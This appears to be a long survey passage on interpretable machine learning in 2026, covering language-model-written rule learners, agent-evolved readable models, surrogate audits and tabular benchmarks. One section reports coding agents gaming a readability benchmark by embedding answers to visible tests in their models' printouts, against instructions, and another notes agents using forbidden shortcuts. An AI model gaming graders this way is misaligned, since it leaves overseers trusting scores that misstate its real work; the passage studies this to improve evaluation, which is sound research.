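Suppose a hospital has four labelled patients, two of whom have diabetes. The rules include glucose below 140 (confidence 10) and body mass index below 30 (confidence 9). If all four patients have glucose below 140, that rule does not separate them, so the program tries body mass index. That rule puts one healthy patient in a separate group and reduces the Gini impurity from 0.50 to 0.33. The program then looks for a rule to split the other three. The hospital does not have to send patient records to the language model.

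The advantage shrinks as labelled cases accumulate. With six cases from a dataset of nursery-school applications, LLMT was 76.2% accurate and logistic regression 55.8%. With 48 cases, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 85.5% to 84.0%. On the diabetes data, LLMT scored exactly 77.0% in all ten trials whether it had eight, 16 or 32 cases. One of its diabetes trees has a single split, on glucose below 125. Each trial used the same test set of at most 100 cases, so small differences on one dataset mean little. Qiu and colleagues warn that the rules will be poor if the language model knows little about the subject, and that they can inherit its biases.

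### How CLIPPER builds a set of rules

CLIPPER, the method by Kumar and colleagues, is meant for larger datasets. It copies the procedure of SLIPPER, the strongest conventional rule learner in their 4,510-run comparison, but a language model proposes each rule. They normally used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set a constant that favours the more common class, and weight the cases so that the two classes count about equally.
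2. Draw up to 100 training cases, with heavily weighted cases more likely to be drawn.
3. Show them to the language model and ask for one rule, written as a Python function, that picks out a group of mostly positive cases.
4. Apply the rule to all the training cases and compute its weight.
5. Keep the rule if it separates the classes well enough. Otherwise, discard it and adjust the constant.
6. Reduce the weights of the cases the rule got right, increase those of the cases it got wrong, and return to step 2.

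The weight of a rule is

α = ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where p is the total weight of the positive cases that the rule matches and q is the total weight of the negative cases that it matches. With n training cases, ε is 1/(2n), which keeps the weight finite if q is zero. To classify a new case, the program adds the weights of all the matching rules to the constant and predicts "yes" if the total is positive.

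In one recorded run, the task was to predict which of 250 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The case weights imply that 60 of them did, which gives a starting constant of −0.57. The language model could use a tool that returned p and q for any condition it tried. For married people with at least a bachelor's degree, p was 0.158 and q was 0.026. Requiring 40 working hours a week lowered them to 0.141 and 0.021. Adding a minimum age of 30 reduced q to 0.016 and left p unchanged, so the language model submitted that version.

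The finished rule matches 17 of the 60 high earners and six of the other 190 people. Its weight is ½ ln(0.143/0.018), or 1.04. If training stopped there, anyone who matched the rule would score −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47, and the model would predict a high income. Before the next round, the program cuts the weights of the 17 high earners to about a third and nearly triples those of the six others, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The next sample is therefore more likely to include married graduates with lower incomes. In a later round, the language model proposed a rule about married managers, but the program rejected it because adjusting the constant helped more.

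### Results on tables

Kumar and colleagues report macro error, the average error rate across datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. The left-hand column covers eight datasets and the right-hand column covers seven.

| Method | 250 training cases | 1,200 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER, 100 cases per round | 23.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER, 100 cases per round | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, all cases | 23.1% | 22.0% |
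| CLIPPER with hints | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Boosted stumps | 22.4% | 21.7% |

With equal samples, the language model wrote better rules than conventional search at all nine training sizes. At 1,200 training cases, its error was 22.5%, against 23.4% for conventional search. But conventional search can easily use every case, and when it did, it outperformed the basic version of CLIPPER at 1,200. On a separate group of datasets, showing the language model larger samples of 200 or 400 cases slightly raised its error, possibly because it estimates statistics less accurately from a long table.

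Adding statistical hints to the prompt did lower CLIPPER's error at 1,200 cases, from 22.5% to 21.7%. For every column, the hints gave the best single condition that SLIPPER's own search had found and how well it separated all the training cases, so this version of CLIPPER is partly a product of conventional search. At 2,000 cases, the two methods were almost equally accurate, with conventional search ahead again at 21.3% error to CLIPPER's 21.6%.

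Kumar and colleagues compare CLIPPER with hints only to other rule learners, not to boosted stumps. The stump model was just as accurate without using a language model, and it was at least as short, with 15 splits. CLIPPER with hints averaged 15 rules at 1,200 cases, and a rule can contain several conditions. On ordinary tables with hundreds of cases, these results give little reason to prefer CLIPPER.

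The rule sets were usually short, with medians of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, but some runs produced as many as 74, so a hospital would need to set a limit.

At 1,200 cases, asking the language model for one rule at a time gave an error of 22.4%, compared with 24.8% when it had to write the whole classifier at once with the same tool. The choice of language model mattered less. Six models, including one small enough to run locally, differed by at most 1.5 points.

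### Results on text

SLIPPER can test only whether a text contains a certain word, while CLIPPER can also use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "any number followed by -year-old". The table gives error rates after training on 750 texts. The shrunken tree was the best of the other conventional methods on the first five collections.

| Collection | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | Shrunken tree |
|---|---|---|---|
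| SMS spam | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube spam | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Average of these five | 14.8% | 26.0% | 21.3% |
| Economics abstracts | 6.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% |

When CLIPPER could test only for words, as SLIPPER does, its average error on the first five collections was 16.4%. Most of its lead therefore came from choosing better words rather than from using more complex patterns. Knowledge of language should help with choosing words, since a language model can list several words for "disappointing" even if each is rare in the training reviews.

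The first five collections have been public for years, so they may have been in the language model's training data. The sixth is a better test because its labels, which record whether a paper on inflation used machine learning, came out after the language model's training ended. CLIPPER still did best, but only by 1.5 points. When it could test only for words, its error was 9.0%, slightly higher than SLIPPER's.

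The rules still misjudge the sentiment of about a quarter of the IMDb sentences. In Buckmann and Hill's tests, GPT-4 was 92% accurate on a different set of film reviews. A short list of patterns can recognise spam but can't cover all the ways of praising or criticising a film.

Kumar and colleagues also compared CLIPPER with RuleChef, another 2026 system that uses a language model to write rules. RuleChef writes a small set of rules and then revises them to correct their mistakes, without reweighting the cases. Both systems sorted bank customers' questions into five types. With 200 training questions, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the test questions, because it usually replaced its first rules with one broad pattern per type. Kumar and colleagues used RuleChef's own benchmark script and settings, but with Flash-Lite as the language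 model for both systems. A stronger model might revise the rules better.

CLIPPER can also write rules that extract values from medical notes, such as a patient's age or sodium level. Flash-Lite's rules scored 93.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of requested values that the rules find. Patterns the researchers had developed with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 95.3. The code for one type of value had a median length of about 80 lines, which a programmer can check but most doctors can't. Some faults are easy to see, though. One rule returns "Female" if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl", so it would return the wrong sex for a boy whose note describes his mother as a 40-year-old woman.

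### What happens without the column names

To test how much CLIPPER relies on background knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of the datasets, columns, categories and classes with meaningless labels such as "a01" and "v1", but left the numbers in the data unchanged. With 250 training cases, the average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

The increase is small, but it is larger than CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER, a conventional search that doesn't use the meaning of names and had an error of 23.1% at this size. So CLIPPER was slightly better than SLIPPER with the real names and slightly worse without them. Without the names, CLIPPER's error rose by 3.3 points for predicting whether water is safe to drink and by 2.5 for predicting reoffending. It fell by 2.2 points for predicting which students go to college, though with a wide margin of error, so expectations based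 on the names may sometimes mislead.

The test can't show why the names help. "Prior offences" may help because the language model learned from its training text that past offending predicts future offending, or because that text included analyses of this same dataset.

Qiu and colleagues found a much larger effect when language models classified cases directly, without training cases. On six newer datasets, hiding the names lowered accuracy by an average of 20 points. Two of these datasets came out after the newest language model, and two were synthetic, so memorized records can't explain the whole effect. But hiding the names also hid the meaning of the classes, so a language model may get them backwards. On the brain-tumour data, accuracy fell from 89% to about 35% for two of the models, well below chance. With 250 labelled cases, CLIPPER can learn from the data much of what it would otherwise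 infer from the names.

### Coding agents that used ordinary algorithms

Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents, which can write and run their own programs, and told them to produce a short sequence of readable rules. In 10 of its 24 runs, the Codex agent with a model called Sol installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits out as if–then rules.

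The researchers wanted to know how well language models write rules themselves, so they treated using an ordinary algorithm to find the rules as gaming the task and repeated the runs with an explicit ban on it. Average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, mostly because of two datasets. The rules from the first runs did not show that an algorithm had found them.

The rules were just as readable and more accurate, so a hospital would have no reason to ban this method. On tabular data, an agent that runs ordinary algorithms and writes out the result may be more useful than one that invents every rule. However, this worked well only for Sol; in the few runs where three other agents installed the library, they did about three to six points worse than the best competing system.

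### An agent that rewrites the learning algorithm

CLIPPER writes one predictor for one dataset. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (May 2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues instead had coding agents write the algorithms that fit predictors to any dataset. They wanted other AI agents to be able to read the resulting models, because such agents increasingly carry out data analysis.

The agent, either Claude Code or Codex, edits a single Python file that defines a type of model, including how to fit it, how it predicts and how to print it as text. A program then scores the new version on its prediction error across 65 datasets with numerical outcomes, and on how well the language model GPT-4o answers questions about fitted models from the printed text alone. The agent reads the scores and tries another idea, typically repeating this 50 to 200 times.

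The second score is an automated version of simulatability. Each test generates artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and fits the model to them. The fitted model might print as "y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01". GPT-4o might then have to state what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are zero. The correct answer is 5.97, and a program checks GPT-4o's answer, allowing a small numerical error. The columns have meaningless names so that GPT-4o can't use background knowledge.

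There are 200 tests of six kinds:

- Which features matter (32 tests)
- What the model predicts for a given input (43)
- How the prediction changes when an input changes (32)
- Which input would produce a given prediction (28)
- What the model's overall structure is (28)
- What the model predicts when the data follow a complicated formula (37)

The agent could see its results on 43 of the tests during the search. Singh and colleagues held back the other 157 to check whether the models were readable in general. A model's readability score is the share of these 157 tests that it passes.

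### A readable printout with a hidden predictor

Nine runs produced 467 working models. Singh and colleagues ranked these models together with 16 existing ones on each dataset, averaged each model's ranks, and rescaled the averages so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Readability score | What makes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 | A pretrained neural network |
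| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | An equation plus a hidden additive model |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Boosted trees |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | A sum of bent lines, one set per feature |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | A tree with four leaves |

HingeEBM appears to be nearly as accurate as TabPFN and four times as readable, but its printed text leaves out part of the model. HingeEBM first fits a sum of bent lines. If enough error remains, it fits an explainable boosting machine to that error and adds the two predictions. The printed text shows only the first part, simplified to one straight line per feature, under the heading "Ridge Regression".

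In one of the paper's examples, the true effect of x₂ is 1.5x₂ when x₂ is positive and 0.3x₂ otherwise, but the printed equation has a single slope for x₂, 1.54. If x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are zero, the printed equation gives about −3.2, while the correct answer is −0.6. The full model should come close to −0.6, since Singh and colleagues say that its hidden part captures the change in slope.

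HingeEBM is not a transparent model, because nobody can work out its predictions from the printed equation, which is a simplified explanation of a larger model. Rudin's objection to explanations that don't match the model therefore applies to it. HingeEBM can still score well on both readability and accuracy because the two are measured on different data. The readability tests use artificial data, often generated by a simple formula that the equation fits well. The accuracy rank comes from 65 other datasets, where the hidden part of the model can account for much of the accuracy. Singh and colleagues don't report how closely the printed equations match the model's predictions on those datasets.

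They openly describe the design as optimizing the display separately from the predictor. Eight of the ten models they highlight do this in some form. The gain is smaller among models that print everything they use. TinyDTDepth2, a very small decision tree, scores 0.71, about the same as the 0.69 for ordinary linear regression.

### Gaming the tests and changing the grader

Some agents cheated more directly, by building models whose printed text contained the answers to the 43 visible tests, which the instructions had forbidden. These models' much lower scores on the hidden tests revealed the cheating. After excluding the models with the largest drops, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between visible and hidden test scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the worst mismatches raises the correlation. The researchers suggest hiding the visible tests too,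 so that an agent receives only its score.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on GPT-4o. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 41 of the models, their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. But GPT-5.4 was stricter and gave HingeEBM only 0.50. The researchers explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

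In another run, a stricter grader, GPT-5.4, scored the models throughout the search, and the agent favoured plain linear models and small trees. One of the best, a linear model that limits extreme inputs, scored 0.73 for readability. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and had the same accuracy rank, so most of the apparent progress disappeared with the stricter grader.

None of these checks involved human readers, who may find different things hard than a language model does. Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important feature correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the prediction only 24% of the time when 12 features contributed. It may have failed at the arithmetic, and a person with a calculator could add up 12 terms. Singh and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, and they propose user studies.

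Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use the similar term "agentic interpretability" for something quite different, a conversation in which a language model helps a person understand the model itself. They accept that language models can partly stand in for people in tests, but consider it critical to measure whether an explanation helps with a real task, such as finding a fault faster.

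### Better data analysis by other agents

Singh and colleagues tested their models on a practical task, with AI agents rather than people as the users. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by human experts. Four agents analysed every dataset, first with standard tools and then with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and rated its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10.

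| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

To check whether the gains came from the prompt, which told the agents to use a particular package, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with the same wording but named imodels or InterpretML instead. Scores changed by between −2.4% and 3.4% for the two Copilot agents and rose by just under 3% for Codex. This is good evidence that the instruction to use a package did not produce the large gains alone. The test doesn't show how much of the gains came from the evolved models and how much came from their documentation, which explained to the agents how to use them.

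The grading is a weaker point, although Singh and colleagues reply that the experts' reference analyses make the judge's task easier. GPT-4o had also graded readability during the search, so a bias towards a certain style of output could have raised both scores. On a mortgage-lending dataset, HingeEBM printed a small coefficient for the applicant's gender, and the score of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6 with the evolved models. A printed coefficient gives an agent something definite to report, but a small one can arise by chance, and HingeEBM's coefficients may not describe its actual predictions.

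## Transparent copies of opaque models, up to the planted-flaw test of November 2026

The equation that HingeEBM prints is a surrogate that describes a model still in use, so it needs evidence of fidelity to that model. Fidelity corresponds to what Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) call descriptive accuracy in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. A surrogate that replaces its model needs only evidence of what they call predictive accuracy, and it may disagree with the old model wherever the old model was wrong.

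### Why average fidelity misleads

Suppose an opaque model flags 20 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. A copy that flags nobody matches the model on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98%, but it does not help explain why the model flags anyone. An auditor can detect this problem by using the opaque model's outputs as the correct answers and computing the copy's sensitivity, which is 0 out of 20.

Two models can also agree without one copying the other. If two unrelated yes/no models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Checking whether the copy repeats the opaque model's mistakes is more revealing than measuring overall agreement.

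### Auditing risk scores with two additive models

An outside auditor often can't query an opaque model and has only past records with the scores it gave. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017; not the group that developed FIGS) describes an audit for this situation. The auditor fits two additive models to the same records. The mimic model predicts the opaque model's score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Each model is a sum of one curve per feature, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's and see where the score departs from the outcomes.

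They first tried the method on two scores whose workings were partly known. One was a formula for judging whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the mimic model gave weight only to the eight that the police said they used.

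The method worked much less well on COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. The mimic model's typical error was 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly over that scale, predicting the average score for everyone would produce an error of 2.9, so the copy would explain only about half of the variation. A random forest copied COMPAS no better, which suggests that the additive form did not cause the poor fit. Adding 3,000 more people lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

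Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked some of COMPAS's inputs and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and reoffending, the mimic and outcome models should make their larger errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a small but clear correlation for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13) and a correlation close to zero for the other three scores the team audited.

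This weakens the audit's most striking result, that COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified. As Rudin argued against ProPublica's analysis, race in a simple copy may stand in for a missing input that is correlated with it, which could produce the same gap. The audit was therefore less reliable for COMPAS, the score in dispute, than for a score that was already simple.

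The outcome models don't depend on copying, so none of this affects them. Their AUCs were within about 0.02 of a random forest's on all four datasets. Someone who wanted to replace one of these scores could fit a transparent model directly to the outcomes.

### A distilled model that beat its source

A replacement can learn from an opaque model without imitating its outputs. In *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to choose the features of a simple model. The features come from a wavelet, a short wave-shaped pattern. Comparing the wavelet with a signal at many positions and widths gives coefficients that measure how strongly the pattern appears at each position and width.

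Their method adjusts the shape of the wavelet to minimise the sum of three quantities:

- the error in rebuilding the original signal from the coefficients
- a penalty for using many large coefficients or for breaking the mathematical rules that wavelets must satisfy
- the total importance that the neural network's predictions give to the coefficients, ignoring signs

The third quantity is smallest when a few coefficients account for most of what the network does. A linear model then uses the coefficients to predict the real outcome.

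In the first application, the researchers studied how cells take in material through small pits coated with a protein called clathrin. From 40 brightness measurements of the clathrin, the model predicted the signal of a second protein, which arrives only if the process succeeds. The final model used 30 numbers, the six largest coefficients at each of five widths. On 1,005 test cases, the neural network had an R² of 0.237 and a standard wavelet 0.197. The distilled model's R² was about 10% higher than the network's, or roughly 0.26. Without the third quantity it was only 0.231, according to Singh and colleagues, so the distilled model needed the network's guidance to outperform it. The learned wavelet detects a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which is what biologists expect when a pit forms and then breaks up.

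The second application was estimating the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. The distilled model uses small filters to count peaks in the maps. Its typical error was 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the neural network and 0.0126 for the best hand-designed filter. The margins of error were about 0.0003, so the distilled model's lower error is unlikely to be due to chance.

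These results show that a distilled model can be more accurate than its source. But in both problems, much of the information is in a repeated shape within the signal, and a table of patients' symptoms has no such shape. The cell model also still leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

### The planted-flaw test

Hospitals can often access a commercial model only through an interface that returns predictions. A language model with a tool for running code could query the interface thousands of times and describe what it finds. Liu and Yang (2026) tried this in *Computation, not weight access*, using neural networks trained on simulated patients. GPT-6 Astra recovered a planted relationship in all 39 runs where it had a calculation tool, and it did as well with predictions alone as with the network's weights.

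The same two researchers then ran a blinded test on real patient data, which they report in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical facts about each of 19,435 patients. On the 11,749 earlier patients, they trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months, and four more to predict death or dependency. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy:

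- Eight copies underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as women with a certain visual defect, by 1 on the log-odds scale. This divides the odds by about 2.7.
- Eight reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- Eight had an implausible step, such as a sudden rise in risk above a blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It had access only to their predictions. The prompt asked for problems of these three kinds but didn't mention planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra also had to write a surrogate for each model. The researchers fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. For comparison, an analyst fitted a mostly additive surrogate to each model.

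| Audited model | AUC, death or dependency | AUC, death | Fidelity (R²), language model's surrogate | Fidelity (R²), analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.941 | 0.925 |

The language model's surrogates were more faithful on average, with an R² of 0.976 against 0.959. They were least faithful for the neural networks, where their log odds differed from the network's by 0.27 on average. If a network predicted a 20% risk for a patient, a surrogate with an error of that size would predict about 16% or 25%.

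The analyst's results show that a surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a flaw in the model it copies. One flawed logistic regression underestimated the risk of patients with both a severe type of stroke and trouble with spatial perception, who made up 11% of all patients. The analyst's surrogate had no term for that combination, so it could not represent the flaw. Yet its R² was at least 0.968 for every version of the logistic regression.

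**Finding the flaws.** The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script that the researchers wrote found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage because the researchers knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the language model's prompt also named the kinds of problem, so the test doesn't show whether a language model would find a flaw that nobody had thought to ask about.

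**False alarms.** The language model reported 1,132 problems in total, with an average of 17 per run on the clean models and ten on the flawed ones. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described real but small steps, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which would help a reviewer who knew that the model had a serious flaw. It would help less otherwise, because 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list. The first item passed the check in only six of those runs, so a hospital should run such a check before anyone acts on a report.

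**New medical knowledge.** Of the 601 unexpected relationships that the language model listed in the clean models, only about 11% held in later patients. Discarding those that failed a check on the earlier patients raised the share to 33%, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary regression. After duplicates were removed, 19 of the language model's relationships held in both the earlier and later patients, and the regression had already found 16 of them.

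The researchers studied one language model and one famous dataset, which GPT-6 Astra may have read about in training, and the planted flaws were large. Even so, the test is much better evidence than earlier demonstrations in which a language model commented on a model's curves, because the researchers knew the correct answers.

### Faithful or short

The language model's surrogates had higher fidelity but used a median of 128 terms, including about 25 products of two inputs, compared with the analyst's 42. Nobody tested how faithful the language model's surrogates would be if limited to 42 terms.

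Some of the extra length probably describes noise, because a faithful copy has to reproduce everything in the opaque model, including accidents of its training data. Most of the unexpected relationships did not hold in later patients. A transparent model fitted to real outcomes can leave such patterns out without losing accuracy. On the stroke data, the logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine predicted at least as well as the boosted trees and the neural network. A hospital choosing between these eight models would not need a surrogate. The case for one is stronger when a hospital can't replace the opaque model, for instance because a supplier owns it.

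### Copying a language model's judgements

Transparent replacements usually do lose accuracy on text, so a faithful copy would be more valuable there. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) copied small language models fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. Each copy is a weighted sum of yes/no inputs with names such as "bad" and "amazing". Copies with a single input matched 76.7% of the language models' decisions on average over six tasks, and copies with 16 inputs matched 88.8%. The 16-input copies matched 98.3% of decisions for spam but only 75.0% for sarcasm.

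The sum is short, but its inputs are words that become active in the language model's internal layers as it reads, and these may not appear in the text. For example, when the model read a complaint that a film was "soooo bad", the input "amazing" was active. A reader can check the addition but not why an input is active. Copies that used only words in the text had a fidelity of 71.7%.

Much of the agreement also comes from both models getting easy texts right. When Gao and colleagues fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the language model's decisions, fidelity was 88.7%, barely different from before. The original copies made the same mistake on 66% of the 281 texts that the language models got wrong.

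In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from two language models that judge whether a request is harmful. The rules have the form "harmful if it asks for a weapon, despite a video-game setting". Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98%. The 98% was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a rule that labelled everything harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, fidelity was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other. People who were shown the rules for XSTest predicted the judge's decisions correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw rules from an older method. This is weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, but the researchers also conclude that people struggled to understand the rules.

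Other researchers ask the language model to write its criteria as programs. The programs in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) score a chatbot's answer on features such as readability, word variety and use of lists. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), which develops the same system, found that a single program rarely works for every input. The system therefore combines several programs and sends uncertain cases back to a language model, much as the earlier cascade sent its uncertain cases to BERT.

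The best results come from a narrower task. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes programs for one search topic at a time, and the programs then label any number of documents as relevant or not. On three standard test collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, and they cost less than $0.50 per topic. Agreement with people is the right evidence that the programs can replace an LLM judge. The method still needs testing on documents stuffed with keywords to fool it.

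A simple model can also match a language model's accuracy without copying it. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) answered 719 multiple-choice questions about diagnoses by counting how often each diagnosis appears near each symptom in a huge collection of text. Suppose diagnosis A appears 1,000 times, 5% of them near "drooping eyelid" and 8% near "double vision". Its score is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 4. If diagnosis B appears 10,000 times, but only 0.2% of them near "drooping eyelid" and 1% near "double vision", its score is 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the method chooses A.

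The counting method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, and OLMo, a small language model trained on the same text, answered 44.1% correctly. They gave the same answer to only 38.3% of the questions. Both were right on 24.8%, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. The counting method is therefore a reasonable substitute for OLMo on this test, but a poor description of how OLMo answers. Both are far too inaccurate for real diagnosis, and the counting method still needs a language model to pick out the symptoms.

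All these methods work because there are only a few possible answers, such as spam or not spam, so a program can count how often the copy agrees with the original. None of them copies open-ended behaviour, such as writing a discharge letter or advising a patient over a long conversation. Two good letters may share few sentences, so agreement can't simply be counted, and a short list of rules can't produce either letter. Researchers can reduce one aspect of the behaviour to a label, such as whether the language model refuses a request, and copy that, but the copy would not predict what the language model writes when it doesn't refuse.

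## Transparent and opaque models in high-stakes decisions: accuracy, human use and law in 2026

By 2019, the main argument for transparent models was that they were as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as opaque ones on tables of ordinary facts. That is harder to claim in 2026, because a new kind of opaque model predicts better on most tables. But a hospital or bank choosing a model also has to consider what the law requires and whether its staff will make better decisions with a model they can read.

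### The accuracy gap on tables

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. A transparent model may still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

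The strongest opaque models have changed since then. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a neural network trained once on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. A hospital then gives it a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with a new patient's data, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. It never produces a printable formula for that hospital's patients.

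The best current evidence comes from TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that TabArena's maintainers chose the datasets from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a ranking of 99 entries from October 2026, including these six.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best entry's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
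| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Opaque | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Opaque | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Transparent | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | Opaque | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | Transparent | 949 | 34.6% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, measures how often one model beats another. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. TabPFN-3.5's lead over the explainable boosting machine implies that it would win on about 39 out of 40 datasets, while XGBoost would beat the same machine on about two out of three.

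The last column shows the size of the gap. On each dataset, TabArena compares a model's error with that of the best entry, then averages the differences. If the explainable boosting machine's error is 100, XGBoost's is roughly 96 and TabPFN-3.5's roughly 85. For yes/no outcomes, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC, so where the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.80, XGBoost might have 0.81 and TabPFN-3.5 0.83. These conversions are rough because they rely on averages across very different datasets.

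Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion therefore still roughly holds for boosted trees, but not for the best foundation models. Elo ratings can make the difference look larger than it is. TabPFN-3.5 leads the additive model by 1,040 points on tasks with numerical outcomes and by 577 on classification, but its error is about 15% lower in both cases. Its Elo lead is larger on numerical outcomes because it wins more consistently there, though by a similar margin.

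The gap between the best entry and the best version of the explainable boosting machine has grown quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, their Elo ratings were 1,569 and 1,292, a difference of 277 points. By October 2026 the difference was about 700, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because Elo ratings depend on which models compete. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every entry in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a highly optimised system that selects and combines models automatically.

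The accuracy gap at a particular hospital may differ from the average over 51 datasets. For instance, on the stroke records that Liu and Yang used for their planted-flaw test, two transparent models predicted as well as boosted trees and a neural network. The ranking also includes no short rule lists or small trees, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a bedside rule would lose.

*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets but included no opaque models. Explainable boosting machines did consistently well on numerical outcomes. On yes/no outcomes, most methods performed similarly, so a modeller who has already decided on a transparent model may lose little accuracy by choosing a short one.

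### Diagnosis without a fixed list of inputs

The difference is much greater on open-ended tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through simulated medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

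Rule lists, small trees and additive models predict one outcome, such as whether a child has a brain injury, from a fixed set of inputs. MAI-DxO instead selects which facts to collect and then chooses among a very large number of possible diseases. The counting method of Jia and colleagues came closer to this task, but it only picked from a few listed answers.

Requiring a transparent model for the entire diagnostic process would therefore mean giving up the AI system and relying on physicians alone. A hospital could still use a transparent model for a single step, such as deciding whether to order a scan. Before relying on MAI-DxO, the hospital would need evidence from real patients, because simulated cases can't show whether patients recover sooner or undergo fewer unnecessary tests.

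### Whether people decide better with a readable model

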